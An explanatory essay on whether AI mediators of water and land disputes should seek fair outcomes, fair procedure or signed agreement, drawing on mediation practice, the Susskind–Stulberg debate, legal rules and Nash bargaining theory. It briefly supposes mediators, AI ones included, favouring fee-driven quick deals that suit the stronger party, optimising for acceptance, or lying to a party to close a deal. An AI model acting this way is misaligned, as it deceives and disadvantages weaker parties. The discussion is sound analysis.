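# Should AI Mediators in Resource Conflicts Aim for Fair Outcomes or for Agreement the Parties Accept?

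## What does a mediator of a resource conflict do, and what could an AI one aim for?

In mediation, a third party helps people in a dispute reach a deal but cannot impose one. People use it for divorces, unpaid invoices and conflicts over border rivers. In the past few years software has taken over parts of the work, and large language models (the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can now run a short mediation on their own. The builders of such a system have to decide whether it should aim for a fair division of whatever is in dispute, a fair process, or simply a deal that both sides will sign. Often one deal meets all three aims. When it doesn't, the choice of aim matters most to people with little bargaining power, who are common in disputes over water, land and fish.

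A mediator, unlike an arbitrator, cannot impose an outcome. The Singapore Convention on Mediation, a UN treaty that helps parties enforce mediated settlements across borders, describes a mediator as a third person "lacking the authority to impose a solution upon the parties". People who go to arbitration agree beforehand to obey the ruling, even if they hate it. In a mediation, the parties consent once to talk and again to sign a settlement. They can leave if they hate what is proposed, so the mediator has to rely on persuasion.

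### From the first interview to the signature

For *MedAIting with the Mediators* (2026), Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues interviewed 21 professional mediators who had practised for an average of 13.6 years. Sixteen were in the United States and five in the United Arab Emirates. The mediators' cases came from workplaces, families, businesses and small-claims courts, so the study is a better guide to mediation in general than to disputes over resources such as rivers.

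A mediator usually starts by interviewing each side alone to learn what the dispute is about and check whether a joint meeting would be safe. All 21 mediators said a case suits mediation mainly if the parties are willing to take part. The mediator then explains the process and works out an agenda. When the talks open, each side sets out its grievances. If the two sides can't bear to be in the same room, the mediator goes back and forth between them.

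The mediator then looks for options. Thirteen of the 21 use caucuses, which are private talks with one side during the negotiation, because people will admit things there that they would never say in front of an opponent. The mediator can also ask blunt questions in a caucus, such as whether a party could actually pay what it is offering. The aim is to find the reason behind each demand. Textbooks teach this with a story about two people who quarrel over an orange. They could each take half, but when asked why they want it, one turns out to need the pulp and the other the rind, so each can have all of the part they need.

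Either the parties or the mediator can propose terms. Mediators in business and small-claims cases are more inclined to recommend them, while divorce and workplace mediators mostly leave the solutions to the parties. Once the parties agree, somebody has to write the deal down, which one mediator said can take seven hours in a complicated case. A written deal can still fall through. The same mediator had a case reopen a year later because one spouse had not yet reviewed the text with a lawyer and would not sign.

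### What is different about a river

*Natural Resources and Conflict*, a 2015 guide for mediators from the UN Department of Political Affairs and the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), draws on the experience of more than thirty practitioners. The first difficulty it describes is that the resource is limited. A mediator can satisfy both parties when they want different things from the same resource, as when one wants an orange's juice and the other its peel, but some shortages leave no deal in which everyone wins.

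But few of these disputes concern a single quantity. Who owns the resource, who may use it, who manages it and who gets the revenue are separate questions, and a mediator can sometimes make progress on one by setting another aside. For example, the guide suggests that because ownership tends to be tied to history and identity, the parties may do better to agree to disagree about it and bargain over use.

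Power is often very unequal, as when a village faces an international mining company. The UN Department of Political Affairs and UNEP recommend training for the weaker side and equal access to technical information, but they concede that mediation is not meant to transform unjust social structures and may be the wrong tool when the imbalance is large enough. Many of the people who will live with the deal take no part in the talks. Herders who pass through once a year and women without formal title to land are easy to leave out. The result may lack legitimacy if a key group is excluded, but inviting everybody can make the talks unworkable.

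Finally, the parties stay neighbours. Farms and towns along a river must keep sharing it after they reach an agreement, and the next year may be drier, whereas two firms that settle an invoice need never deal with each other again.

The dispute over the Colorado River in the western United States illustrates most of this. The states that share the river spent years negotiating behind closed doors. *Feds Will Soon Impose New Framework on Colorado River* (Myskow, 2026) reported that in June 2026, during the river's worst water year on record, the federal Bureau of Reclamation announced it would impose a ten-year plan if the states could not agree. They did not reach a deal, and the federal government stepped in with a framework that summer. *Years of Colorado River talks failed to produce a deal* (Cohen, 2026) reported that more people are now questioning the secrecy of the talks, a complaint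 about procedure that would apply however the water was divided.

### Where AI comes in today

Scholars of online dispute resolution call the technology used in a dispute the "fourth party". It may support the human third party or replace that person. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, traces the phrase to Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin.

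Some AI tools serve only one side. Parties and their lawyers use AI to judge how strong their case would be in court, and negotiators can practise against it. Harvard's Program on Negotiation has publicised one negotiation coach, ACE, from Michael Morris of Columbia University. ACE bargains with users and then comments on their mistakes. Its developers worked from transcripts of negotiations between business students.

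Other tools assist a human mediator. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI interviews each party privately before the first meeting and writes a report for the mediator. Its developers tried this design on a conflict between roommates. Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed 21 mediators, and 16 were interested in an AI that would help during sessions without taking over. The mediators' experience with AI so far is mixed. One described a case where an AI suggested a settlement figure, the parties fixed on it, and the talks stalled.

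An AI can also mediate disputes itself. In an experiment, *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators. There are products too. Plentisoft's *Resolution.inc Announces Launch of AI-Powered Dispute Resolution Platform* (2026) says a Denver company launched a platform on 4 December 2026 where businesses, customers and AI agents can settle disputes by agreement and mediation. Courts are moving more slowly, and Jason Ward's call for Canadian courts to host AI mediation for families, reported in CBA National Magazine's *Le bien-fondé de la médiation judiciaire assistée par IA* (2026), remains a proposal. For water, the idea is more tentative still. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) suggests using language models to moderate meetings where many groups have a stake.

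An assistant can leave the choice of aim to the human it works for, but an AI that mediates alone has to choose for itself. A small example makes its options easier to see.

### One hundred units of water

Suppose upstream farmers and a downstream city must divide 100 units of water a year. The farmers value each unit at 1. The city values each of its first 60 units at 2 and has no use for more. A reservoir holds the water, and its operator releases none until both sign an agreement, so without a deal both get nothing.

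The values are utilities, which are numbers for how much a party values an outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. A party's fallback, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point, is what it gets if there is no deal. Here it is zero for both parties. The zone of agreement is the set of deals that every party prefers to its fallback. It is very large in this case, because any division that gives each side some useful water is better for both than no deal.

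A deal is Pareto-efficient if no change would make one party better off without making another worse off. In the example, an efficient deal hands out all the water and gives the city no more than 60 units.

| City's water | Farmers' water | City's utility | Farmers' utility | Pareto-efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 10 | 95 | Yes |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 50 | Yes |
| 60 | 40 | 120 | 40 | Yes |
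| 90 | 10 | 120 | 10 | No, 30 units go to waste |

All four deals lie in the zone of agreement. Efficiency rules out waste but doesn't guarantee fairness, since the first deal is efficient and still leaves the city with almost no water.

Adding a second issue can make both sides better off. Suppose the parties can also exchange money, utilities are measured in money, and each side starts with 50 units. Ten more units are worth 20 to the city, and giving them up costs the farmers 10. If the city buys them for 15, its utility rises from 100 to 105 and the farmers' rises from 50 to 55. These are joint gains, which come from trading concessions on issues that the parties weigh differently. A mediator who knows what each side cares about can find such trades, which is a large part of the case for having one.

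In any real negotiation, the parties' fallbacks largely determine which deals they will accept. Suppose a government announces, roughly as the Bureau of Reclamation did, that without a deal it will give the farmers 40 units and the city 30 and leave the rest in the river. The farmers now gain from a deal only if they get more than 40 units, and the city only if it gets more than 30. Of the four deals in the table, only the equal split is still in the zone of agreement. The deal that gives the city 60 units leaves the farmers with 40, which they would get anyway, so they have no reason to sign it. The announcement has shrunk the zone of agreement without changing anyone's needs or the amount of water. Unequal power often takes the form of unequal fallbacks. For example, a city with a second reservoir can wait for a deal when farmers with a crop in the ground can't.

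### Three aims

A mediator that aims for a fair outcome succeeds if the final division meets a stated standard of fairness. The standard has to be stated because different standards can favour different splits. Giving each side fifty units divides the water equally, but those units are worth 100 to the city and 50 to the farmers, so someone who cares about equal benefit will want a different split. Bargaining theorists have proposed several rules. The best known, the Nash solution, maximises the product of the parties' gains over their fallbacks. Equality alone would be a poor instruction for an AI mediator, because an impasse, a negotiation that ends without a deal, is equal too.

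A mediator with the fair-procedure aim succeeds if the parties reached their deal through a process they had good reason to respect, for instance one in which each side could speak and knew the relevant facts, and the mediator did not lie to them. A mediator with the acceptance aim succeeds if the parties agree or, in a more demanding version, if they agree and report that they are satisfied.

In the river example, a mediator can achieve one of these without the others. If the farmers are desperate, they might sign for 10 units and leave the city with 90. Both sides accept, and the farmers may even thank the mediator, but the deal fails any standard of equal shares and wastes 30 units. If the mediator instead openly proposes 50 units each, the farmers, whose families have irrigated this land for a century, might regard an equal split as theft and walk out. The proposal met the standard of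 equal shares, but nobody got any water. In a third case, the farmers would have held out for 60 units, but they settle for 50 because the mediator falsely tells them that the city is about to leave. That deal is equal and both parties signed it, so it fails only on procedure, and the farmers may never find out about the lie. A fishing village at the river's mouth, which needed some of the water to stay in the river and which nobody invited to the talks, could object to all of these deals.

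Acceptance is easy to verify by checking for a signature, so builders are likely to aim for it by default. In Wolters Kluwer's *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, the developer of an experimental service called Claudius ADR described giving a language model the papers from twelve past disputes. In every one, the model proposed a figure within 10% of the actual settlement. Twelve cases are few, and the developer had refined the prompts beforehand, but the choice of measure matters more. The model was judged by how close it came to what the parties had accepted, so if the richer side had worn down the poorer one in some of those disputes, a good score would mean reproducing that.

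Financial incentives push in the same direction. Garcia Ayala and colleagues point out that an agent whose owner earns a fee for each agreement may come to favour quick agreements, and therefore the party best placed to decide quickly. They reasoned from imagined designs and did not build any, but the incentive is clear enough.

Human mediators have no settled answer that the builder of an AI mediator could copy. Sophie, a divorce mediator in the interviews, thought that pushing people towards an agreement oversteps the role. Another mediator, Stephen, recalled a husband who wanted his wife "on the street", and said he had worked on the man until the terms were fair. A third, Ana, takes cases in which a client who has suffered domestic violence knowingly gives up what a court would award in order to leave the marriage sooner. That is a bad deal when measured against the client's legal rights,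 but it is far from obvious that a mediator who blocked it would be helping the client. Lawrence Susskind and Joseph Stulberg were already arguing in print about the mediator's duty in environmental disputes in 1981.

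## Must a mediator answer for the fairness of the outcome?

The argument began in the spring 1981 issue of the *Vermont Law Review*, where Susskind (1981) proposed in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem* that mediators of environmental disputes should answer for the agreements they help produce. Susskind taught urban planning at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and environmental mediation was then less than ten years old. Stulberg, who taught at Baruch College and had mediated between unions and public employers, replied that a mediator who took on that duty would no longer be a mediator.

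### Why a dam is not a pay dispute

The standard model of mediation at the time came from labour disputes. If the union and the employer were happy with their contract, and the contract held, people assumed the mediator had done a good job. Susskind thought this test worked for labour because everyone knows who the two sides are, both fear a strike, and they can correct their mistakes when they bargain again in a few years.

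A dispute over a dam has many sides, and no law settles in advance who they are. A group that wants to stop the dam may gain from delay and have no reason to bargain. The damage can be permanent, and much of it may fall on people who took no part in the talks or who are not yet born. Other towns may treat the deal as a precedent. Susskind overstated one contrast by reproducing a table in which environmental disputes happen "one time only". That is true of siting a dam, but farmers and a city that share a river every year are more like a union and an employer, who must deal with each other repeatedly.

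He wanted a broader test of success, and he adapted seven criteria from the negotiation scholar Roger Fisher:

1. The result seems fair to the wider community.
2. It reconciles the parties' interests well. A neutral observer has to confirm this, because the parties may not see that they have missed joint gains.
3. It is consistent with the principles behind earlier practice.
4. It sets a good precedent.
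5. The parties reached it quickly and at low cost.
6. The process improved relations between them.
7. The parties accept it readily and comply with it.

Acceptance is only one of the seven criteria, and it is listed last. Susskind did not weight them, although they can conflict. For example, consulting everyone a dam would affect helps meet the first criterion but makes the fifth harder to meet.

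From this list he drew three responsibilities. A mediator should ensure that people who have a stake in the outcome but take no part in the negotiations have their interests represented and protected, that agreements are as fair and stable as possible, and that the community understands the agreements as the parties intended and can treat them as good precedents.

Following the mediator Gerald Cormick, he also advised mediators to refuse a dispute if power is so unequal that a mutually acceptable agreement is unlikely, and probably to leave if any party seeks a deal that would be unjust to someone else, whether or not that person is at the table. He was thinking of cases where a strong party holds out and a weak one accepts a small gain because the alternative is nothing, as the desperate farmers do when they sign for 10 units of water. The advice could hurt these farmers, because if the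 mediator leaves and the talks collapse, they get no water at all.

### The Foothills dam

Susskind illustrated this with three cases, and Stulberg later attacked the one about Denver's water. In the 1970s the Denver Water Board wanted to build a dam, a reservoir and a treatment plant on the South Platte River, about 25 miles southwest of the city. The plant, called Foothills, would treat 125 million gallons a day at first and could grow to 500 million. Denver was paying for everything, but part of the site was federal land. The dam also needed a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had to consult the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA and local environmental groups argued that Denver could manage without the plant if it saved water, and that the extra capacity would be used to water lawns. They also feared more suburbs, more smog and the loss of a canyon valued for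 its wildlife.

The Water Board did not want to compromise over the Foothills project. High Country News' *Water Board sues critics of the Foothills project* reported that the Board was suing the EPA and other regulators for $36 million. The Board rejected mediation in 1977, when Congresswoman Pat Schroeder suggested it, and again in 1978, when she tried to bring in professional mediators from Seattle. It then accepted Congressman Tim Wirth's offer to mediate. Wirth had already written a letter supporting the project, so the Board expected him to help its side.

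In June 1978 Wirth got the Board, the EPA and the Corps to agree that the Corps would study the dam and the alternatives to it. Once they had the study, he gave the three of them drinks and dinner, opened the talks at ten at night and kept everyone there until they had a deal. He brought in the environmental groups only afterwards. He had wrongly assumed that their best-known member, John Birmingham, could speak for all of them, but the others settled for a few minor changes.

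The Board got its permit and the dam site it wanted. The EPA got a compulsory water-saving programme, stricter than the one the Board had planned. The opponents of the dam also won work to improve the stream and a guaranteed minimum flow, which would leave more water in the river than before construction. The Board accepted a citizens' advisory committee and agreed to pay the environmental groups' legal fees from years of lawsuits. Each side thought it had done better than it would have in court.

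The judge in those lawsuits nevertheless refused to sign the consent decree, the court order that would have confirmed the settlement, and wrote three pages about its faults. He doubted that it was legal or ethical for the Board to pay its opponents' lawyers, and he questioned whether a court could enforce a mediated settlement. But he did not try to block the deal, and the parties carried it out without him. It was still in place a year later, partly because breaking it would have brought bad publicity.

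The people who drink and pay for Denver's water had no chance to choose anyone to negotiate for them. Susskind thought the deal might leave them with severe shortages and raise housing costs.

His other cases had similar gaps. In Washington State, mediators picked ten people to negotiate over a flood-control dam on the Snoqualmie River, which the governor had vetoed twice. In December 1974 all ten agreed to a dam on a different fork of the river and to land-use controls that would keep the valley rural. The rest of the Seattle region, which might have wanted the jobs and taxes from development, had no say. The plan failed after the state elected a new governor. At the Brayton Point power station in Massachusetts, David O'Connor spent eleven months mediating a switch from oil to coal. The owner agreed to install more pollution controls, and the state agreed to set emission limits that would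 last at least ten years. The negotiators never seriously considered staying with oil, and the public took no direct part in the talks, although the switch threatened to worsen acid rain across the Northeast.

The negotiators in all three cases were satisfied, so the cases are good evidence that satisfied parties can overlook other people. They are much weaker evidence for Susskind's remedy, because none of them shows a mediator who had solved this problem. By his own account, the mediators wanted above all a deal that the parties would accept, and he could not tell from the records whether any mediator would have walked away from an unjust deal.

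### "Philosopher-kings"

In *The Theory and Practice of Mediation*, Stulberg thought that a mediator has to be neutral about what the parties agree to. An intervenor who is committed to a result and has the power to push for it is, he thought, doing a different job. He did not deny that Wirth had been useful. Parents, police officers and school principals also settle quarrels by pressuring people.

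His best argument is that parties would be much less willing to confide in a mediator who wanted a particular outcome and could use the information to get it. Suppose a negotiating team is divided over one of its own demands. It would be foolish to tell the other side, but if it trusts the mediator, it can admit the problem in private. The mediator can then make a show of urging everyone to drop the demand, so that the team gives way without losing face.

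Stulberg also worried that nobody could predict what a committed intervenor would do. He might break confidences, or schedule meetings when difficult people couldn't come. The parties in Denver had to wonder whether Wirth might punish them in Washington over something unrelated, and the deal's security depended on his political career. The parties can predict how a neutral mediator will behave because the job determines it.

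Neutral mediators can still press the parties hard. In one of his examples, from a labour dispute, the mediator takes the union aside and points out that most of its members already have 33 days off a year, and that the employer wants more hours of work and so won't agree to five extra days of holiday. The mediator may say all of this, but may not call the union's demand unreasonable or unfair.

Stulberg then examined the duties Susskind proposed for mediators. To guarantee that a deal had captured all the joint gains, a mediator would have to consider every technical solution, find out what everyone affected wants, and forecast jobs, taxes and population under each plan. Even a mediator who could do this would lack the authority to hold up a deal that the parties wanted. He wrote that giving mediators that power would "permit philosopher-kings to participate in the affairs of the citizenry".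 He also did not accept that environmental deals are special because they close off the future. A wage settlement can hold back public transport and so add to air pollution for years, yet people do not ask labour mediators to veto them. If mediation protects the public badly, he said, people should choose another procedure.

He did allow the mediator to withdraw as a last resort. If an employer and a union agree on a racist hiring policy, the mediator should press them on whether it is legal, would survive public scrutiny and could be defended as a general principle. If they still want it, the mediator may leave, but as a moral agent and not as part of the job.

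This exception weakens his position more than he admits. Once parties know that a mediator will walk out over racism, they know that the mediator is not neutral about every outcome, and telling them the limits at the start would be more predictable. Stulberg anticipated this and saw nothing wrong with parties knowingly hiring someone who announced such limits, but he thought the service needed a different name. The disagreement is therefore partly about what to call the service, but his point about secrets applies whatever people call the person they are talking to.

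A third article in the same volume, McCrory's *Environmental Mediation*, objected mainly to Susskind's idea that people affected by a deal should be able to sue the mediator. A mediator might then face a claim for damages because the settlement had not maximised joint gains, and McCrory expected qualified people to stop volunteering. He also doubted that there is a single "public interest" for a mediator to protect. But he agreed that mediators should remind the parties of identifiable outsiders, and he cited a principle of Cormick's that falls between the two positions: the more a deal affects people who are not at the table, the more responsibility the mediator has to keep them in the parties' minds, without imposing anything on their behalf.

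### The wetland at the river's mouth

The river example shows the limit of that principle. Suppose the city takes 60 units of water and the farmers take 40. Both sides sign happily, and the deal is efficient between the two of them. But the fishing village at the river's mouth depends on a wetland that will dry out unless 15 units stay in the river. Say those 15 units are worth 45 to the village but only 15 to the farmers.

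If the village can pay the farmers 20 to leave that water in the river, the farmers gain 5, the village gains 25 and the city loses nothing. The original deal missed these joint gains because the village was not invited. In this case, a mediator can bring in the village without taking any view about fairness, by pointing out to the farmers that they would profit from including it.

But if the village has no money, any water given to the wetland makes the farmers or the city worse off without compensation. The original split is then Pareto-efficient even when the village counts as a party, and the only remaining objection is that it is unfair. Future residents are by definition in this position, because they can neither pay nor sign.

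Stulberg's neutral mediator would ask the farmers and the city whether any outsider has the power to stop the deal. This helps the village only if it has a lawyer or a friend in the ministry. Otherwise the answer is no, and the talks move on. A mediator who relies on this question will therefore overlook the people Susskind most wanted to protect, those he called "inarticulate or powerless".

### Thirty years later

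The two men took up the subject again at a conference at Marquette University in September 2011, on a panel with the mediator Bernard Mayer. The transcript appeared as *Core Values of Dispute Resolution* (Mayer, Stulberg and colleagues, 2012). Susskind now said that a good outcome is fair in the eyes of the parties, efficient, stable and wise, where "wise" means roughly that the parties used the information they had. He said he had never imagined a mediator speaking for an absent group. The mediator can warn the parties that people they have left out might block the deal, suggest showing those people a draft, and deliver it to them.

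Stulberg asked Susskind about a fourteen-year-old who doesn't want to take part in her parents' divorce mediation, although the result will affect her. Susskind said he would suggest to the parents that a guardian represent her. If both parents refused and he could not persuade them, he said, the only way he knew to insist was to leave. This is much weaker than the duty to "ensure" protection that he had described in 1981.

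Stulberg (2012), in *Must a Mediator Be Neutral?*, also made a concession, although he presented it as a defence. He first distinguished neutrality from impartiality. For example, a tenant refuses to pay two months' rent because the landlord painted the flat white when she had asked for dark blue. In most of the United States, the law would require her to pay. A mediator who tells her to pay is impartial if he would say the same to any tenant, but he is not neutral, because he has decided how the case should end. On their own, the tenant and landlord might agree that she will repaint the flat, that the landlord can have it painted back at her expense before she moves out, and that he will forgive the unpaid rent.

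In Stulberg's view, a mediator must be neutral about outcomes but never about the process. He imagines officials who want help with a policy on wolves that are damaging farmland, but who want only government agencies at the talks. He would press them on how farmers and conservation groups will be heard, and would decline the job if his taking part would deny those groups any meaningful say. He and Susskind nearly agreed about absent parties. Both would argue for bringing them in and would leave if the exclusion was bad enough.

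He went on to list six features of a just process. The participants can make their own decisions, nobody permanently gives up a basic freedom, the terms could in principle be made public, the people affected can take part and raise what matters to them, everyone has adequate information, and the process has room for people whose values conflict. He claimed that if all six are present, whatever the parties agree is just. But the second and third features limit the deal itself. They rule out a contract to be someone's servant for life, and a settlement that works only because the parties keep an illegal payment secret. Stulberg complained that Susskind's word "wise" covertly introduced an outside standard, but he had done something similar with these two features.

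Mayer thought that both of them were asking the wrong question. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About Neutrality*, Mayer (2012) argued that mediators cannot guarantee a fair result but cannot avoid affecting it, since they help one side whether they stop a party from dominating the conversation or let it continue. He saw neutrality as only an honest intention, and would rather have mediators be open about their role and focus on how the talks are set up. On the panel he described an Alaska study that randomly assigned families in child-protection cases to either the usual process or three hours of preparation with the mediator beforehand. The prepared families reached fuller and more durable agreements. He gave no figures, but the idea is attractive because the extra time helps the weaker side without requiring the mediator to choose an outcome for it.

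### Which premises survive when the mediator is software?

Near the end of the panel discussion, Susskind described a bleak 2050 in which each party types its complaint and last best offer into a computer, an algorithm typically splits the difference, and the result arrives by email. He hoped people would instead solve each problem on its own facts, which he was sure no automated system could do. Language models can now interview the parties and look for trades between them, so his contrast between people and automated systems no longer holds, and the older arguments are worth reviewing one at a time.

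The argument about secrets applies almost unchanged to AI mediators, because it depends on the parties' incentives rather than on who is listening. The city will keep quiet about its second reservoir if it knows that the system favours whoever needs the water most. With software, parties may also worry about who else can read the conversation, which Stulberg did not have to consider. If they suspect that the operator keeps records, or that the water ministry runs the system, they may tell it very little even if it has no preference about the outcome.

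The objection about predictability is weaker than it was. A company can publish the fairness standard its system uses, and outsiders can run the same dispute through the system a hundred times to see whether it keeps to that standard. Nobody could test Congressman Wirth this way. Publishing the standard proves little by itself, because language models do not always follow their instructions, but people can at least test the system before they rely on it.

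Some of the work that Stulberg thought impossible has also become easier. A computer can compare thousands of ways to run a reservoir. Someone still has to ask the villagers what they want, but an AI could interview every one of them, which few human mediators would have time to do. The farmers and the city would learn from their answers what the village stands to lose. But the interviews would not give the AI the authority to bargain away the village's water, so that problem would remain.

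The objection that a mediator lacks the authority to decide what is fair is stronger when the mediator is an AI. Denver's voters could at least have voted Wirth out. When a company builds a standard of fairness into its system, a few employees may decide what is fair in thousands of disputes in places they have never seen. But builders who tell a system to take any deal that both sides will sign also make a choice for all those disputes, and it favours the stronger side, so the objection is not a reason to prefer the acceptance aim. Mayer's point that every intervention affects the balance of power applies to software too.

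Stulberg relied on the mediator's conscience to handle the racist hiring agreement. But the parties to an AI mediation can't assume that the system will refuse to help with such an agreement unless its builders have trained or instructed it to, so someone has to design a rule for when it should withdraw.

An AI mediator is easier to hold accountable in one way. Susskind was troubled by people who mediate only once, since firing them achieves nothing. An AI system is used in case after case, and customers can drop the company behind it and perhaps sue it. But the customers are the farmers and the city. The village has no contract with the company and may never learn that there was a mediation.

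### What the rules require

The main professional code in the United States, the Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators, is closer to Stulberg's view than to Susskind's. Three organisations, including the American Bar Association, adopted the current version in 2005. Standard I is about self-determination, meaning that each party decides voluntarily and makes free and informed choices about both the process and the outcome. A mediator may not undermine this to get a higher settlement rate or a bigger fee, so a mediator who seeks signatures without caring how they are obtained is breaking the code. Standard VI adds a duty of procedural fairness. According to Stulberg, the law professor Michael Moffitt urged the drafters at a public meeting in 2004 to write "procedural fairness" instead of just "fairness", and they did. The standards contain no general duty to make the outcome fair. They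 also require mediators to be impartial but not neutral, which Stulberg regrets. They have no legal force unless a court or regulator adopts them.

The United Nations, by contrast, distinguishes impartiality from neutrality. Under its 2012 Guidance for Effective Mediation, UN mediators should run a balanced process and have no material interest in the outcome, but they also uphold certain universal principles and may need to tell the parties so. For example, they cannot endorse a peace agreement that grants amnesty for genocide or war crimes. The guidance is for armed conflicts, and a dispute over irrigation will seldom raise anything so grave, but it shows that a mediator can announce a short list of forbidden outcomes in advance and still be called a mediator.

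There is also a legal standard for dividing rivers that cross borders. The 1997 UN Watercourses Convention, in force since 2014, requires states to use a shared river in an "equitable and reasonable" way. Article 6 lists factors that states should consider, including the climate, each state's needs, the population that depends on the water, existing uses and the available alternatives. The convention has no formula for weighing these factors, although states must give special regard to vital human needs when uses conflict. An AI mediator therefore could not calculate the equitable share from the convention, but it could check whether the parties had discussed each factor.

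The convention also gives absent parties some protection. Under Article 4, if a planned agreement would significantly affect a state's use of the river, that state is entitled to join the consultations and, where appropriate, the negotiations. States must also protect the river's ecosystems, which would include the wetland. But only states hold these rights and duties, so a fishing village has to hope that its government will speak up for it. The convention does not apply if the river lies entirely within one country.

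The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the only set of rules here that deals directly with AI. Its high-risk systems include those that help a judge to research and interpret facts and law and to apply the law to a case. They also include systems for similar use in alternative dispute resolution, which covers mediation, arbitration and other ways to settle disputes out of court. A recital, which is a guide to how courts should read the Act, limits this second group to systems used in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in this category.

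Under this wording, a system that tells the farmers what a court would probably award them looks high-risk, while one that only carries offers between the parties may not be. This could give builders a reason to keep their mediator from discussing the law, even though a weak party often has the most to gain from knowing its rights. A provider that meets all these duties still does not have to show that the settlements are fair.

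## Which divisions do bargaining theorists call fair?

The Watercourses Convention gives no formula for an equitable share of a river, but economists who study bargaining have produced many. In the river example, the best-known formulas give the farmers between 40 and 70 of the 100 units of water. Each formula follows from a short list of conditions, called axioms, so a mediator who defends a division as fair has to defend the axioms behind it.

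### A dispute as a set of points

John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950) introduced the model that most of this work still uses. Each deal the parties could make is a point (f, c), where f is its utility to the farmers and c is its utility to the city. These points form the feasible set S. The fallback is also a point, d = (f₀, c₀), and the pair (S, d) is a bargaining problem. A solution, or bargaining rule, is a function R that selects one point of S for every such problem.

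In the river example, S contains every point with f between 0 and 100, c between 0 and 120, and 2f + c ≤ 200. The last condition holds because a unit that is worth 1 to the farmers is worth 2 to the city. The fallback is (0, 0). The efficient deals lie on the line c = 200 − 2f, from f = 40 to f = 100.

The theory also assumes that S is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains this with a couple who can't agree whether to go to the park or the movies. They can toss a coin, and each of them values the toss at the average of the two outings. The utilities therefore have to reflect how people feel about risk. Farmers whose utility equals their number of units are indifferent between 50 units for certain and a coin toss for 100 or nothing.

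The model leaves out much of what a lawyer would ask about. If a dispute over drinking water and a dispute over ornamental ponds have the same S and d, every rule of this kind assigns the parties the same utilities in both. Economists call this welfarism. Who irrigated first, or who polluted the river, can matter only by changing somebody's utility or fallback. A model can instead describe the goods themselves, as most of economics does. *Axiomatic Bargaining on Economic Environments with Lotteries* (de Clippel, 2009) recovered Nash's result this way, but had to add a condition that preferences about unavailable options make no difference.

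### Nash's four conditions

Nash asked what a reasonable rule would have to satisfy, and settled on four conditions:

1. Efficiency. R(S, d) is Pareto-efficient.
2. Symmetry. If f₀ = c₀, and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then R(S, d) gives both parties the same utility.
3. Scale invariance. Utilities are like temperatures, which people can state in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If someone replaces f by pf + q and c by rc + s, with p and r positive, the rule must select the same deal as before.
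4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a smaller set T lies inside S, has the same fallback and still contains R(S, d), then R(T, d) = R(S, d). Removing deals that the parties would not have chosen changes nothing.

He proved that exactly one rule meets all four. Among the deals that leave neither party below its fallback, it selects the one that maximises

(f − f₀) × (c − c₀).

For the river, this product is f(200 − 2f) = 200f − 2f². Its slope, 200 − 4f, is zero at f = 50. The Nash solution therefore gives each side 50 units, which are worth 50 to the farmers and 100 to the city. The product is 5,000, compared with 4,800 if the farmers get 40 units.

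The conditions leave (50, 100) as the only possible solution. Scale invariance lets us divide the farmers' utilities by 50 and the city's by 100, so (50, 100) becomes (1, 1) and the line of efficient deals becomes f + c = 2. If the city could use all 100 units, the feasible set would be the whole triangle under that line, which would look the same if the parties swapped places. Symmetry would then require equal utilities and efficiency would require a point on the line, so the solution would be (1, 1). The real feasible set is this triangle with a corner cut off, because the city can use at most 60 units. It still contains (1, 1), so by the fourth condition (1, 1) is still the solution.

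The general proof follows the same steps. After rescaling, no feasible point can lie beyond the line f + c = 2, because the parties could then get a higher product from a lottery between that point and (1, 1).

The last step is the controversial one, because it gives a city that can use only 60 units as much as a city that could use 100. Thomson (2022) reports in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining* that Nash himself expressed misgivings about the fourth condition in 1953. Luce and Raiffa objected in 1957 that removing options can hurt one party in particular, so the solution should shift against that party. The river case fits their description, because the deals in the missing corner were the ones the city would have liked best.

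### Rules that replace one condition with another

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced Nash's fourth condition with individual monotonicity. Under this condition, a party should not end up with less when new deals become possible and the other side's best possible result stays the same.

The Nash solution can fail this test. Suppose the efficient deals, written as (farmers' utility, city's utility), lie on straight lines from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0). The Nash solution is (75, 75). A new canal then moves the efficient deals to the line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). Whatever the farmers get, the city can now have at least as much as before. But the Nash solution moves to (100, 70), so the city's utility falls by 5.

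The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its best possible gain. If f₁ and c₁ are the most that each party could get from a deal the other would accept, the solution is the highest feasible point where

(f − f₀) / (f₁ − f₀) = (c − c₀) / (c₁ − c₀).

For the river, f/100 = (200 − 2f)/120, so f = 62.5. The city gets 37.5 units, worth 75, and each side gets 62.5% of the most it could have hoped for. Adjusted winner, a procedure for dividing several items, uses a similar idea.

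This proof starts from a smaller set instead of a larger one. Rescaling puts the fallback at (0, 0) and makes each party's best result 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky point then has equal coordinates, (k, k). The set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (k, k) and (0, 1) is symmetric, so its solution is (k, k). The real feasible set contains this one and has the same best results, so neither party may get less than k. Since (k, k) is efficient, neither can get more unless the other gets less.

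The rule's weakness is that it rewards a party for increasing its demand. If the city planted lawns until it could use all 100 units at the same value per unit, its best possible result would rise from 120 to 200. The farmers' allocation would then fall from 62.5 units to 50, even though neither the river's supply nor the farmers' needs had changed.

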